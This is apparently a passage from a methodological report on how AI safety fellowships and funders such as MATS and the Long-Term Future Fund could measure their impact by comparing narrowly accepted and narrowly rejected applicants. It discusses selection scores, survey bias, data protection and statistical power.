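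An evaluator could also have a language model score the same application many times and use the variation between scores to estimate the noise, as Eckles and colleagues' method requires. Repeated scoring would miss any mistake the model makes every time, but their method still works if the noise is underestimated. MATS has already re-run the résumé labelling on two earlier cohorts. Scores produced afterwards can't create a cutoff in rounds that were decided without them, but an evaluator could add them to the traits used in a matched comparison.

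The model also advised on whether each applicant suited each mentor they had applied to. It recommended 91 per cent of the 9,143 pairings. Mentors listed the applicant in 3 per cent of the recommended pairings, compared with 0.7 per cent of the others. The model had recommended 97.7 per cent of the pairings that ended in a listing, which the analysis presents as a strength, but recommending 91 per cent of all pairings at random would have included about 91 per cent of them.

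### What clearing the cutoff changes

If the composite score alone had decided which applicants reached the mentors, the share who did would have jumped from 0 to 100 per cent at a single cutoff. In the empirical track, the share rose more gradually.

| Applicants by composite | Reached the mentors | Made a mentor's list |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 16% | 0.9% |
| Second fifth | 30% | 2.7% |
| Middle fifth | 31% | 3.0% |
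| Fourth fifth | 58% | 8.4% |
| Highest fifth | 99.7% | 28.7% |

About a quarter of the applicants in the lowest three fifths reached the mentors, although MATS describes them as almost never doing so. There may still be a clear jump within the fourth fifth, where the cutoff probably lies, but checking would require the individual scores.

To estimate the fellowship's effect, an evaluator needs the chance of getting a place to jump at the cutoff, and that jump is bound to be small. In the fourth quintile, about one in seven of the people who reached the mentors made a list. Across the track, roughly three quarters of the people on a list got an offer. Someone who just cleared the cutoff therefore had perhaps a 10 per cent chance of an offer. Someone who just missed it had a lower chance, though not always zero, because MATS let some people bypass the cutoff. The jump is thus probably below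 10 percentage points, and dividing by it would multiply any error in the outcome by more than ten, compared with about six for the NIH's R01 grants.

The results of the 14 lowest-scored people who reached the mentors by the regular route are no guide to applicants just above the cutoff. Their average composite was 0.06, far below that of the people MATS rejected, probably because they got in through another track and had no meaningful score in this one. None of them made a list, which is why one figure in the analysis seems to show that the first stage is almost zero.

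Reaching the mentors could also help applicants who don't get a place. Nearly two thirds of those whose applications reached the mentors went on to a work test, an interview or some other contact with a mentor, which might teach them something or lead to a job. Dividing by the first stage would wrongly credit that benefit to the fellowship. An evaluator could instead report the effect of reaching the mentors, but MATS's donors are paying mainly for the fellowship.

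Pooling rounds would be difficult because only the summer 2026 cohort is known to have had this cutoff. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* explains that mentors ran the selection in two earlier cohorts and shared it with central reviewers in a third. For autumn 2026, according to MATS's current page, applicants now apply to mentors before the central review instead of after it. One successful applicant, in *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, describes writing answers for nine mentors or groups within about a week and being turned down by eight.

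### Offers and the waiting list

The cutoff between an offer and the waiting list is closer to the decision an evaluator wants to study. All 189 people who received an offer or joined the waiting list had impressed at least one mentor, and their rank largely decided who got a place. The 63 people on the waiting list are a natural set of near misses.

However, the lists are short. MATS counts 257 listings across 46 mentors or groups, an average of fewer than six each. Each list therefore has only a few people near the cutoff, and they have ranks but no scores. Some people were on several lists, so an applicant who missed the cutoff with one mentor could still get a place with another. An evaluator would have to define a near miss as someone who missed the cutoff on every list.

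Mentors could also influence which applicants ranked above the cutoff. Unlike an NIH reviewer, a mentor with two places presumably knows that the cutoff will fall after the second name and that the third is likely to go on the waiting list. If the second choice was clearly better than the third, the comparison would have selection bias. Some applicants may also have got places from the waiting list after others declined, and the published tables don't show how many did.

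Matching on the composite score would remove only some of this bias, because mentors looked for things it doesn't measure. Among empirical applicants who reached the mentors, if we pick one at random who made a list and one who didn't, the first has the higher composite score 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the score were unrelated to making a list.

MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compared how mentors ordered the names on 25 lists with those people's composite scores. The correlation ranged from −0.60, where the mentor tended to prefer people with lower scores, to +0.88, where the two orders nearly matched. Lists of five or six people can produce such extremes by chance. But mentors working on interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, did seem to favour mathematics and research skills, while those working on how to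 control or oversee AI systems seemed to favour software engineering and soft skills.

### Ways around the cutoff

MATS let some people reach the mentors without clearing the composite cutoff. It advanced 14 people because they scored in the top tenth on a coding test and 133 because the language model had recommended them for a particular mentor. Fourteen former trainees of one mentor failed the central review, but eight of them still made a mentor's list, probably through that mentor's separate selection process.

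Of the 14 people advanced for their coding scores, five made a list. According to the analysis, this route added clear value, because none of the 14 lowest-scored regular entrants made one. That comparison group was odd, so a fairer benchmark is the 19 per cent of all empirical applicants at this stage who made a list. The coding group's rate was 36 per cent, but its 95 per cent interval runs from 16 to 61, so it may have been no better than average. Of the 133 people the model had recommended, 17 per cent made a list, close to the average.

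These exceptions wouldn't bias a fuzzy design if the evaluator kept everyone on the side of the cutoff where their composite score had put them, as with out-of-order funding at the NIH. MATS recorded who took each route, so this is possible. But the three routes account for at most 161 of the about 260 people from the lowest three fifths who reached the mentors. Some of the rest may have come through another track, since applicants could choose several. An evaluator would need each track's rules to determine which cutoff applied to each person.

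The exceptions may also explain a contradiction in the analysis. The analysis recommends rejecting everyone below about the 30th or 40th percentile of applicants who now reach the mentors, on the grounds that almost none of them make a list. But the figures in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, which cover 575 empirical applicants, don't show a percentile below which almost nobody makes one.

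| Tenth of applicants, from lowest composite | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a mentor's list | 19% | 7% | 30% | 2% | 28% | 16% | 26% | 28% | 35% | 38% |

The third tenth did better than the eighth. By these figures, rejecting everyone in the lowest three tenths would have removed about 32 of the 130 people whom mentors listed. Many of those 32 may have come through the special routes, in which case the floor could hold for everyone else. But the table mixes the two groups, so it doesn't support the recommendation. It also doesn't show how mentors treat regular applicants near the cutoff, which an evaluator needs to know to estimate the first stage.

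### How well applications predict performance

During the fellowship, mentors rate fellows out of ten on their skill in the field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested how well application data predicted the average of these ratings in three cohorts. The data explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation, in samples of 57, 67 and 55 fellows. However, the text gives the share as below 25 per cent in every cohort, and the overview gives it as "at most ~25%". A summary page, MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, repeats the three percentages but gives the first two sample sizes as 37 and 58.

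The true figures are probably lower than those in the table, because a model with many predictors and few people explains some of the variation by chance. If each of the three résumé labels counts as one predictor, the model had five predictors in the first cohort and nine in the others. Adjusted R², the standard correction for chance fit, then reduces the shares to about 0, 23 and 12 per cent.

Even so, applications may be more informative than these figures suggest. MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted, who are more alike than applicants in general. The ratings are also imprecise. A single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation across the four scales, which suggests that mentors don't judge each quality separately. An evaluator couldn't use the ratings as the outcome in a near-miss comparison, because rejected applicants don't have any.

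MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports the best-known finding from these data. Applicants with higher coding test scores were more likely to get into each of three cohorts, but among those admitted, the scores had almost no positive correlation with mentors' ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and +0.02). The analysis recommends giving the test little or no weight. But collider bias could produce this pattern even if the test were useful. Applicants with poor coding scores probably got in only because they were strong in other ways, and those strengths would raise their ratings. The test may be a poor guide to research ability, but data on admitted fellows can't show that it is useless for choosing among applicants.

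The composite has had only one early test against later work. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found almost no correlation (+0.05, interval −0.17 to +0.26) between the composite and the results of a take-home test that 87 applicants did for one group of mentors. The composite could still be useful, because the interval is wide and MATS had already removed most people with low composites.

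Application data did somewhat better at predicting which fellows later published. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports a model that, given one fellow who published and one who didn't, rated the first more likely to publish 72 to 78 per cent of the time. Those figures are also too favourable, because the model was tested on the same fellows it was trained on, only 21 of them in one cohort.

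### Ratings of junior researchers

Experienced people also find it hard to pick out promising newcomers. The researcher LawrenceC argues in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) that applicants shouldn't read much into a rejection, and quotes an anonymous senior researcher's exercise. The senior researcher listed 60 people who had been junior and already motivated by AI safety when they first met, and compared how promising each had seemed then with how promising they seemed by the time of the exercise.

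The average rating rose by only 0.05 points on a 10-point scale. But the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, which is large given that most ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people who now seemed most promising had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average" to the researcher.

The researcher had kept no record of the early ratings and guessed them afterwards. Knowing how people turned out may have made those guesses closer to the later ratings. If so, first impressions were even less reliable than the exercise suggests. But some of the changes must reflect real growth rather than mistakes in the early ratings. The first impressions also came from a single meeting, which provides less evidence than an application with tests and references.

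Mentors often ask applicants to propose a project, but judgements of research ideas are also unreliable. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers recruited from MATS and the research centre Constellation scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. When two researchers independently compared a pair of proposals, they preferred the same one 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance.

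The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement with researchers outside the pair rose to 68 per cent, but only when the first researcher was strongly confident. Across all judgements it was 49 per cent. Each researcher compared proposals that the same model had written in answer to the same question, so the proposals may have been more alike than those of real applicants, and mentors might agree more often about people. Baig and colleagues also tested AI models on 92 pairs of proposals with a clear favourite. The best model chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. MATS's language model mostly assesses experience and skills, so this result doesn't show that MATS's composite score is unreliable.

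As with NIH scores, noise that makes it harder to pick the best people also makes near misses a better comparison group.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's threshold

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) uses its scores more directly than MATS does. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes its process as of August 2023. One fund manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score passed a threshold, then set at 2.9. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, averaging about $34,600.

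For that article, a manager ranked every application from the previous six months by average score, so the fund still had scores for rejected applicants, at least in 2023. Because passing the threshold led to approval, the first stage could be much larger than at MATS's composite cutoff.

The people who gave the scores also knew the threshold, which weakens the comparison. Suppose two managers give an application a 2 and a 3. The average is 2.5, and the application fails. If a third manager likes it and adds a 5, the average rises to 3.3 and the fund approves it. The narrow winners would then include people whom a manager had made a special effort to rescue. An evaluator should look for bunching of average scores just above the threshold and check whether borderline applications that won had more scorers than those that lost.

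The fund says its scores are precise only near the threshold, because managers mainly want to know whether an application will pass. When the answer is obvious, they don't take much care over the number. An evaluator should therefore use only scores close to the threshold, since a line fitted to more distant scores would be based on rough guesses.

Changes in the threshold make it possible to compare applicants who had equal scores but applied before and after a change. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 by August. An application with an average of 2.7 would have been funded in June 2023 and rejected in August. The fund raised the threshold because it was short of money, not because of any particular applicant. But it also reported more and better applications that year, and managers may have changed how they scored. The comparison would have to account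 for both.

Outsiders can see only fictional borderline applications, which the fund's staff created by blending real ones for the 2023 article. A manager also described a typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wants to do independent research. In this description, the applicant shows some commitment and above-average ability but has no exceptional achievements, and the managers don't find the proposal compelling. A near-miss comparison would mostly estimate the effect of funding people like this.

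In November 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published another fictionalised list of narrowly rejected and narrowly accepted applications, without identifying which were which. They range from $6,000 for a part-time project on making AI models easier to interpret to $175,000 for three years of doctoral research. Pooling grants of such different sizes would give an average effect that might not describe any of them well.

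### Which records could support a study

Other funders of AI safety research include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving (known as Open Philanthropy until 2025) and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. A funder marked "unknown" in the table may still keep records. An evaluator would have to ask each funder whether it scores applications numerically, whether it uses those scores in its decisions, and whether it keeps the scores of rejected applications.

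| Programme | Score kept | Cutoff used | Rejected applicants recorded | Data open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, central review, summer 2026 | Composite from 0 to 4 | Roughly the top 600 reached the mentors; exact score unknown | Yes, with scores and the last stage reached | Summary tables only |
| MATS, mentors' lists, summer 2026 | Rank on each list | Offers went to the top of each list and the rest joined a waiting list | Yes, but only those on a list have a rank | Summary tables only |
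| Long-Term Future Fund | Average of managers' scores from −5 to +5 | 2.9 in August 2023; current threshold unknown | Yes, with scores, in 2023; current practice unknown | Fictionalised cases and totals only |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Coefficient Giving | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute grants | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

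## Following up the applicants AI safety programmes reject

MATS and the Long-Term Future Fund have kept scores for applicants they rejected, but an evaluator also needs to know what those applicants did next. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 AI safety training programmes and found that none had published what their rejected applicants went on to do.

### An audit of 17 programmes

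Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, looked at what they publish about their results. The programmes ranged from research fellowships such as MATS to BlueDot Impact, which teaches introductory courses. An AI system searched for the findings and extracted them, then Thomas-Walters checked every figure against the live web page.

| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
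|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method alongside the headline figure | 2 |

Checking the live pages would catch a figure the AI system had made up, but not a report it never found. The zero for comparison groups is still probably right, since Ryan Kidd of MATS offered an alumni survey as evidence when replying under the audit.

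Unpublished studies of rejected applicants may exist. According to Kidd, the funder Coefficient Giving has made several highly detailed assessments of MATS's impact but never shared them publicly. Kidd expects that it did the same for its other large grantees. Outsiders can't tell whether those assessments included follow-up of rejected applicants. They may not have, because a grantmaker can decide that a programme is the best option available without estimating what its fellows would have done otherwise.

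Thomas-Walters found two programmes' figures on alumni careers only in promotional material. LASR Labs claimed in recruitment posts that 90 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and the Talos Fellowship gave a figure of 70 per cent (58 of 83) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot reports that 25 per cent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such a role or say how many graduates it counted.

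Thomas-Walters also suggests that the programmes with the most money share the least detail. AI Safety Camp, which runs short team research projects for newcomers on a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Kidd replied that the camp did this because its fundraising was going badly, and that MATS tries to share a lot of data despite having the biggest budget. Kidd's explanation of the camp's decision is plausible, since a programme whose funder is satisfied has little reason to pay for an evaluation.

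The audit has already had some effect. ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps and was not among the 17, responded by publishing an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good says the assessment includes a response rate, a full cost per outcome and an attempt to allow for people who didn't respond. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to have one for its next cohort. MATS is also working on an updated analysis.

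Even a very small programme can attempt a comparison. Future Academy, a careers programme in the effective altruism movement, had a control group. It cost $229,726, or about $11,000 per fellow, which implies around 21 fellows. Its organisers list evaluation among their main challenges and warn that their conclusions could easily change within six months.

### What alumni report about themselves

In 2024 MATS asked alumni of its first four rounds about their current work, job applications and publications, and how the fellowship had contributed to them. Seventy-two alumni (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 49 per cent had a job or internship in AI safety research and another 29 per cent were doing such research independently.

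That total of 78 per cent of respondents is about 56 of the roughly 157 alumni. The share for all alumni would be 36 per cent if none of those who didn't reply were doing AI safety research, and 90 per cent if all of them were.

MATS also reports that for 78 per cent of respondents, their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. Only 68 per cent had published anything, so this presumably means 78 per cent of those who had, or about 38 people. Because MATS pools the two answers, it is unclear how much the fellowship mattered. If all 38 answered "possibly" and meant a one in five chance that the work would not have happened, the fellowship would account for about 16 per cent of the respondents' publications. If they all answered "probably" and meant four in five, it would account for about 62 per cent.

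Separating the answers wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that alumni can't observe what would have happened to them without the programme. A fellow who wrote a paper on her mentor's project can truthfully say that the paper wouldn't exist without MATS, but she might have written a different one elsewhere. To judge that, she would need to know whether another programme would have taken her, who would have supervised her and whether she would have kept going without a programme or supervisor.

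Personal accounts can still add information that job records lack. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, would not exist without the MATS fellowship. An evaluator could ask how the founders met and what they had planned beforehand to learn how the fellowship helped, even if nobody can measure how much.

Thomas-Walters also notes that 30 per cent of alumni in the survey said they would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That is a good reason to worry about selection bias, but alumni might also have been willing to come unpaid because they didn't expect to find similar mentorship or peers elsewhere. In the same survey, 72 per cent called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of its value,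 and 82 per cent said the same of their peers.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on the fellowship's impact. Some of the figures also need checking. The table covers 106 respondents, and its rows add up to about 95 per cent working at an AI safety organisation and 81 per cent at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable AI models), so at least three quarters would have to be in both groups. The text gives a lower range for the share at AI safety organisations, 50 to 80 per cent or more.

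The text also ranks connections and credentials above skills as ways MATS helped, but the most common answer in the table was better research or technical skills, with 32 people, compared with 30 for a stronger résumé and 24 for professional connections.

The 2025 survey shows why evaluators should measure outcomes at a fixed interval after the decision. In the earliest cohort in the table, 70 per cent of respondents had published since the fellowship, compared with 33 per cent in the latest. The later fellows had much less time to publish, so the drop doesn't show that the fellowship got worse.

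### Alumni in public records

Programmes can avoid low response rates by looking people up online instead of surveying them. For BlueDot's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, staff searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for the 342 people to whom they had offered places. They judged that 18 were working on AI safety when the course accepted them, and that 123 were by the time of the search.

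Of the 105 newcomers to the field, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety, so attributing all 105 to the course would overstate its effect. BlueDot believes that the course helped those 85 find useful roles sooner, and that most of the other 20 would not have entered the field without it. It based those judgements on the applications, what people did afterwards and a survey of alumni.

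BlueDot could have tested them by following up the 108 of that year's 450 applicants who did not get an offer. They had filled in the same form as the accepted applicants, including a CV or LinkedIn profile, and staff could have searched for them in the same way. If a quarter of the rejected applicants who wanted an AI safety career had found one anyway, fewer of the 85 could be credited to the course. An evaluator would still need to match the two groups on experience or use their scores.

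AI Safety Camp's outside assessors combined a survey with tracking of participants. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. The assessment concedes that the camp attracts people who are already interested, so even those whose involvement jumped afterwards may not have needed it. (Yagudin had attended the camp, though Holton carried out the investigation independently.)

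Kairos (2026), which runs a large mentoring programme called SPAR and supports university groups, had an AI agent search for former participants in full-time AI safety roles. Staff checked each person by hand and confirmed about 80. Kairos calls this count conservative but doesn't give the total number of participants, which is needed to calculate a rate. It attributes a large fraction of these careers mainly to its own programmes, partly because many of the people had attended no other AI safety programme. This makes it less likely that another programme was responsible, but some of them might have entered the field without any programme.

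For the largest collection of alumni records, Chris Clay went through more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships and asked for help working out how many would have entered the field without one. As far as Thomas-Walters could tell, nobody has taken this up. The dataset can't answer the question alone, because everyone in it got a fellowship. Nuño Sempere's review of Long-Term Future Fund grantees has the same limit, since it covers only people the fund paid.

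### Faster careers and filled vacancies

Kidd objects that MATS mainly aims to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the deciding factor in every hire. An evaluator who checked only whether people eventually entered the field would miss any speed-up. But measuring a speed-up also requires a comparison group, to estimate how quickly people would have entered the field without MATS. In the 2024 survey, 10 per cent of alumni said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14 per cent said by one to six months. These answers relied on alumni guessing when they would have published without the programme.

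Suppose 60 of 100 narrow winners enter the field after six months, and 60 of 100 near misses enter after 18 months. Counting entrants after one year gives an effect of 60 percentage points, while counting after three years gives no effect. Neither count shows that the 60 winners started a year earlier, so the evaluator needs each person's start date.

Tracing applicants also can't show whether the field gained a researcher. As Thomas-Walters points out, a hire adds little if the employer would otherwise have found someone equally good. If a narrow winner gets a job over a near miss because of the fellowship, the comparison shows a gain of one job, even though the employer would have filled the vacancy either way. None of the 17 programmes has published anything on this.

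Employers would have to answer this question. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has come closest, by noting 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering. The question matters most for junior researchers. In a review cited by Thomas-Walters, Weronika Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, and suggests the field is shorter of senior mentors, grantmakers and experienced managers than of junior researchers.

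### Finding the people a programme turned down

People's jobs and papers are largely public, so evaluators could look up rejected applicants as BlueDot and Kairos looked up participants. An AI agent could cheaply do the initial search for hundreds of names.

The search has to work equally well for narrow winners and near misses. Former fellows may be easier to find, because their profiles mention the fellowship and its website may list them. Suppose each group has 100 people, 50 of whom work in AI safety, and the search finds 90 per cent of the winners' jobs but only 70 per cent of the near misses'. If the evaluator treats everyone else as outside the field, the counts are 45 and 35, and the fellowship appears to raise the share working in AI safety by 10 percentage points when it has no effect. Recording "not found" separately from "works elsewhere" would expose the problem. The evaluator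 should also search using only the details on the application form, and hide any mention of the fellowship from whoever decides which jobs count as AI safety work.

The follow-up needs a written rule for who counts as working in AI safety. Clay judged this by eye. Kairos counted only full-time roles at organisations that it considers committed to the mission, while MATS includes independent research. Independent research is particularly hard to compare, because a former fellow may use the term for a few months between jobs that a rejected applicant would call unemployment.

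Evaluators can use surveys to find work that never appears in public, such as confidential policy advice, and to ask about other offers. Someone replying to the audit suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they are doing now. That would cost $3,150 for the 63 people on MATS's summer 2026 waiting list, or about $104,000 for all 2,077 applicants who received no offer. Fellows should get the same payment. Fewer than half of MATS's alumni answered its 2024 survey, so an evaluator can't assume that people it rejected would be more willing to answer. A paid survey of a random sample from each group might be most useful as a check on the public search.

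Programmes already contact the people they reject. MARS, one of the 17, has sent rejected applicants a second message about a month later with more advice and encouragement. A similar message could include a short survey.

Later applications are another source of information on rejected applicants, because anyone who applies again submits a new CV. SPAR received 6,000 applications in a recent round, according to Kairos, so a few large programmes might hold recent CVs for many of the people MATS rejected. But these files can only supplement a search for every rejected applicant, because studying only those who reapplied would risk the collider bias that complicates the NIH evidence on early setbacks.

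### Places won at another programme

Many people apply to several fellowships, so some of the applicants MATS narrowly rejected will have attended another one. Among the 647 alumni in Clay's dataset, 12 per cent had done another fellowship beforehand and 11 per cent did one afterwards. The equivalent figures for rejected applicants are unknown.

Suppose any fellowship raises the chance of working in the field from 40 to 60 per cent, and 40 of 100 near misses win a place elsewhere. Then 48 of the near misses end up working in the field, compared with 60 of 100 narrow winners. This gap of 12 percentage points is the right figure for a donor deciding whether to support this one programme while the others continue. A funder that supports many of the programmes, as Coefficient Giving does, would also want to know the effect of having any fellowship at all, which is 20 points.

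Dropping the 40 people would bias the comparison in the same way as dropping rejected applicants who later won a grant, so the evaluator should keep all 40 and record where they went.

Programmes also help the people they reject. Horizon's Career Accelerator, for example, has invited its best rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington and put them on lists for recruiters. This help can shrink the measured effect, as can the bridge grants that Canada's health research funder pays.

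### Consent and data protection law

Programmes collected applicants' CVs and scored them to decide whom to admit. Thomas-Walters warns that a programme shouldn't simply reuse this information to study careers. It needs either fresh consent from past applicants or a documented assessment that its "legitimate interests" justify the study. It should also replace names with codes for the analysis and report nothing about any individual.

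These conditions reflect European and British data protection law, the GDPR, which can also cover American programmes that recruit people in Europe. The law treats research as compatible with the purpose for which an organisation first collected the data, provided that safeguards are in place. The organisation still needs a legal basis for the study and normally has to tell people about it. The same rules apply to searching for someone's current job, because that involves collecting new personal data.

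The choice of legal basis affects the estimate. If a programme asks past applicants for consent, former fellows will probably agree more often than rejected applicants. Among those rejected, people who still hope to work in AI safety may be the most likely to reply, which would make the near misses look more successful than they were and the fellowship look less useful than it was. Relying on legitimate interests, with a right to object, would probably lose fewer people.

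For future rounds, Thomas-Walters recommends adding a checkbox to the application form for consent to follow-up. Applicants would answer before they knew the result, so those narrowly accepted and those narrowly rejected should agree at about the same rate. The form would have to make clear that refusing doesn't hurt anyone's chances.

Some applicants have already agreed to let programmes share their profiles with other AI safety organisations. But they agreed so that they could hear about jobs and courses, and an evaluator shouldn't assume that their consent covers a study of their careers.

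### Kairos's shared database

Organisations now share those profiles largely by hand. Singh (2026), in *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please*, describes asking a contact at another organisation for its list, waiting for access to an online spreadsheet, searching it and exporting the right names. Kairos is building a database called Talent Commons to replace this process, and is piloting it with several organisations in the US. It would hold information about programme participants and job applicants, who could view their profiles, add to them or opt out at any time. *Contract Software Engineer*, a job notice on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, names MATS, Horizon and 80,000 Hours as examples of organisations the database would connect.

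Kairos built it mainly for recruiters but also wants it to support a system for tracking programmes' impact. Thomas-Walters thinks it provides most of the infrastructure a follow-up study would need. It could certainly show when someone whom MATS rejected later joined SPAR or applied for a job at a safety organisation, which no single programme's files can do.

Talent Commons would be less useful for tracking people who leave AI safety. They have little reason to keep their profiles current and some reason to delete them, and rejection may make both neglect and deletion more likely. An evaluator would therefore still need the programme's own list of applicants and scores, and would have to search elsewhere for applicants who had left the database. Kairos has not said whether Talent Commons will store selection scores.

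If recruiters use the database to find strong applicants whom fellowships had no room for, more of these near misses will get jobs without a fellowship. Evaluators would then need to separate cohorts that applied before the database opened from later ones.

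## What a study of AI safety applicants could detect

An AI safety programme that has kept its scores and can trace its rejected applicants could run a near-miss comparison. The result would be informative only if enough applicants scored near the cutoff, and even the largest programmes have few such applicants.

### The study proposed with the audit

After auditing 17 programmes, Thomas-Walters proposed a study in which each programme would use its stored application scores to identify narrow winners and near misses, then look up what they did next. The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and the second would be publication. Neither requires a survey. Thomas-Walters would pool the programmes because most cohorts are small. The fallback is to compare admitted applicants with near misses directly, without fitted lines.

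Thomas-Walters says that all these programmes have numerical scores on file. Each programme would still have to show that its scores helped decide who got in. MATS had made its summer 2026 offers by 10 May, so the 18-month outcomes for that round will be complete by November 2027. For earlier rounds, an evaluator would need whatever rankings the mentors kept.

A programme that analysed its own records could publish a favourable result and drop an unfavourable one, as someone pointed out in reply to the audit. Another reply recommended registering the outcome definitions and the analysis publicly before anyone sees the data. The registration should state which rounds count, how close to the cutoff an applicant must be, whether independent research counts as full-time work, and how to treat people who got in from the waiting list. The study would be more convincing if the programme gave its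 scores to an outsider before anyone looked up the outcomes.

### What one round could show

MATS made 126 offers in its summer 2026 round and put 63 people on the waiting list. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the smallest effect that an evaluator could reliably detect would be about

2.8 × √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p is the share of people working in AI safety and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. The 2.8 combines two conventions: a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (the study's power). With p near one half, the formula gives 2.8 × 0.077, or about 22 percentage points.

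A fellowship that raised the share working in AI safety from 40 to 62 per cent would therefore probably produce a statistically significant result, but one that raised it from 40 to 50 per cent would do so only about a quarter of the time. If the evaluator observed a difference of 5 percentage points, the 95 per cent interval would run from roughly −10 to 20 points. That would not show that the fellowship fails, because concluding that the effect is negligible requires an interval that excludes every effect large enough to justify the cost.

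Detecting a 10-point effect takes about 390 people in each group. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples the sample. If some rejected applicants find places at other fellowships and this shrinks a 20-point gap to 12 points, the evaluator needs about 270 people in each group instead of 100.

### The cost of adjusting for rank

These figures are based on the assumption that, without the fellowship, the people with offers would have done no better than those on the waiting list. But mentors ranked them higher, and may have been right to. If they would have entered the field 8 percentage points more often anyway, simply comparing the two groups would add those 8 points to the estimated effect, and a larger sample wouldn't remove them.

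Fitting lines to the ranks can remove this bias, but it makes the estimate less precise. Schochet (2009), in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations*, concluded that a regression discontinuity typically takes a sample three to four times as large as an experiment does. The World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, a guide by the economist David McKenzie, gives Schochet's formula for the multiplier:

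1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between an applicant's score and getting a place. In an experiment ρ is zero and the multiplier is 1. In a near-miss comparison the winners all have better scores than the losers, so ρ is high and the data contain less information about which of the two made the difference.

The multiplier depends on how the scores are spread. With equal numbers of winners and losers, it is 2.75 if the scores follow a bell curve and 4 if they are evenly spread. With a two-to-one split, as between MATS's offers and its waiting list, the figures are 2.46 and 2.97, according to tables in an earlier version for the US Institute of Education Sciences (2008). The smallest detectable effect grows with the square root of the multiplier, so for MATS it rises from 22 points to between 34 and 37. Even that range assumes the 189 people form one ranked list, when they are spread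 over dozens of short ones.

The formula also assumes that straight lines fit the whole range of scores and that everyone benefits equally, so the Institute of Education Sciences report says its multipliers are probably a lower bound. Methodologists now recommend using only the scores near the cutoff, which discards much of the sample. Using data from four education studies, Deke and Dragoset (2012) found in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* that the multiplier with this approach was between 9 and 17.

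The table gives the number of people needed on each side, with equal groups and an outcome near 50 per cent.

| Effect to detect | Groups that chance alone separates | Lines fitted to all scores | Lines fitted near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 100 | 270 to 390 | 880 to 1,670 |
| 15 points | 170 | 480 to 700 | 1,570 to 2,960 |
| 10 points | 390 | 1,080 to 1,570 | 3,530 to 6,660 |

The last column counts everyone in the sample, including people whose scores the analysis discards. Its multipliers come from data on schools and pupils, so they are only a rough guide to fellowships.

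The required sample is also inversely proportional to the square of the first stage, which is the difference in attendance rates between the two groups. Suppose 13 of the 126 people with initial offers decline, and MATS fills their places from the waiting list. Then 90 per cent of the people with initial offers attend, as do 21 per cent of the comparison group. This first stage of 69 points roughly doubles the required sample. With the adjustment for rank as well, the round could reliably detect only an effect of about 50 points, which would mean that the fellowship changed the career outcomes of half the people near the cutoff.

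The cutoff on MATS's composite score is far less useful because it mainly decides who reaches the mentors. Passing it probably raises an applicant's chance of getting the fellowship by less than 10 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point effect of the fellowship would therefore take at least 100 times as many people as it would if the cutoff alone decided who got in. That is 39,000 people on each side of the cutoff, before any adjustment for score, and the whole round had 2,203 applicants.

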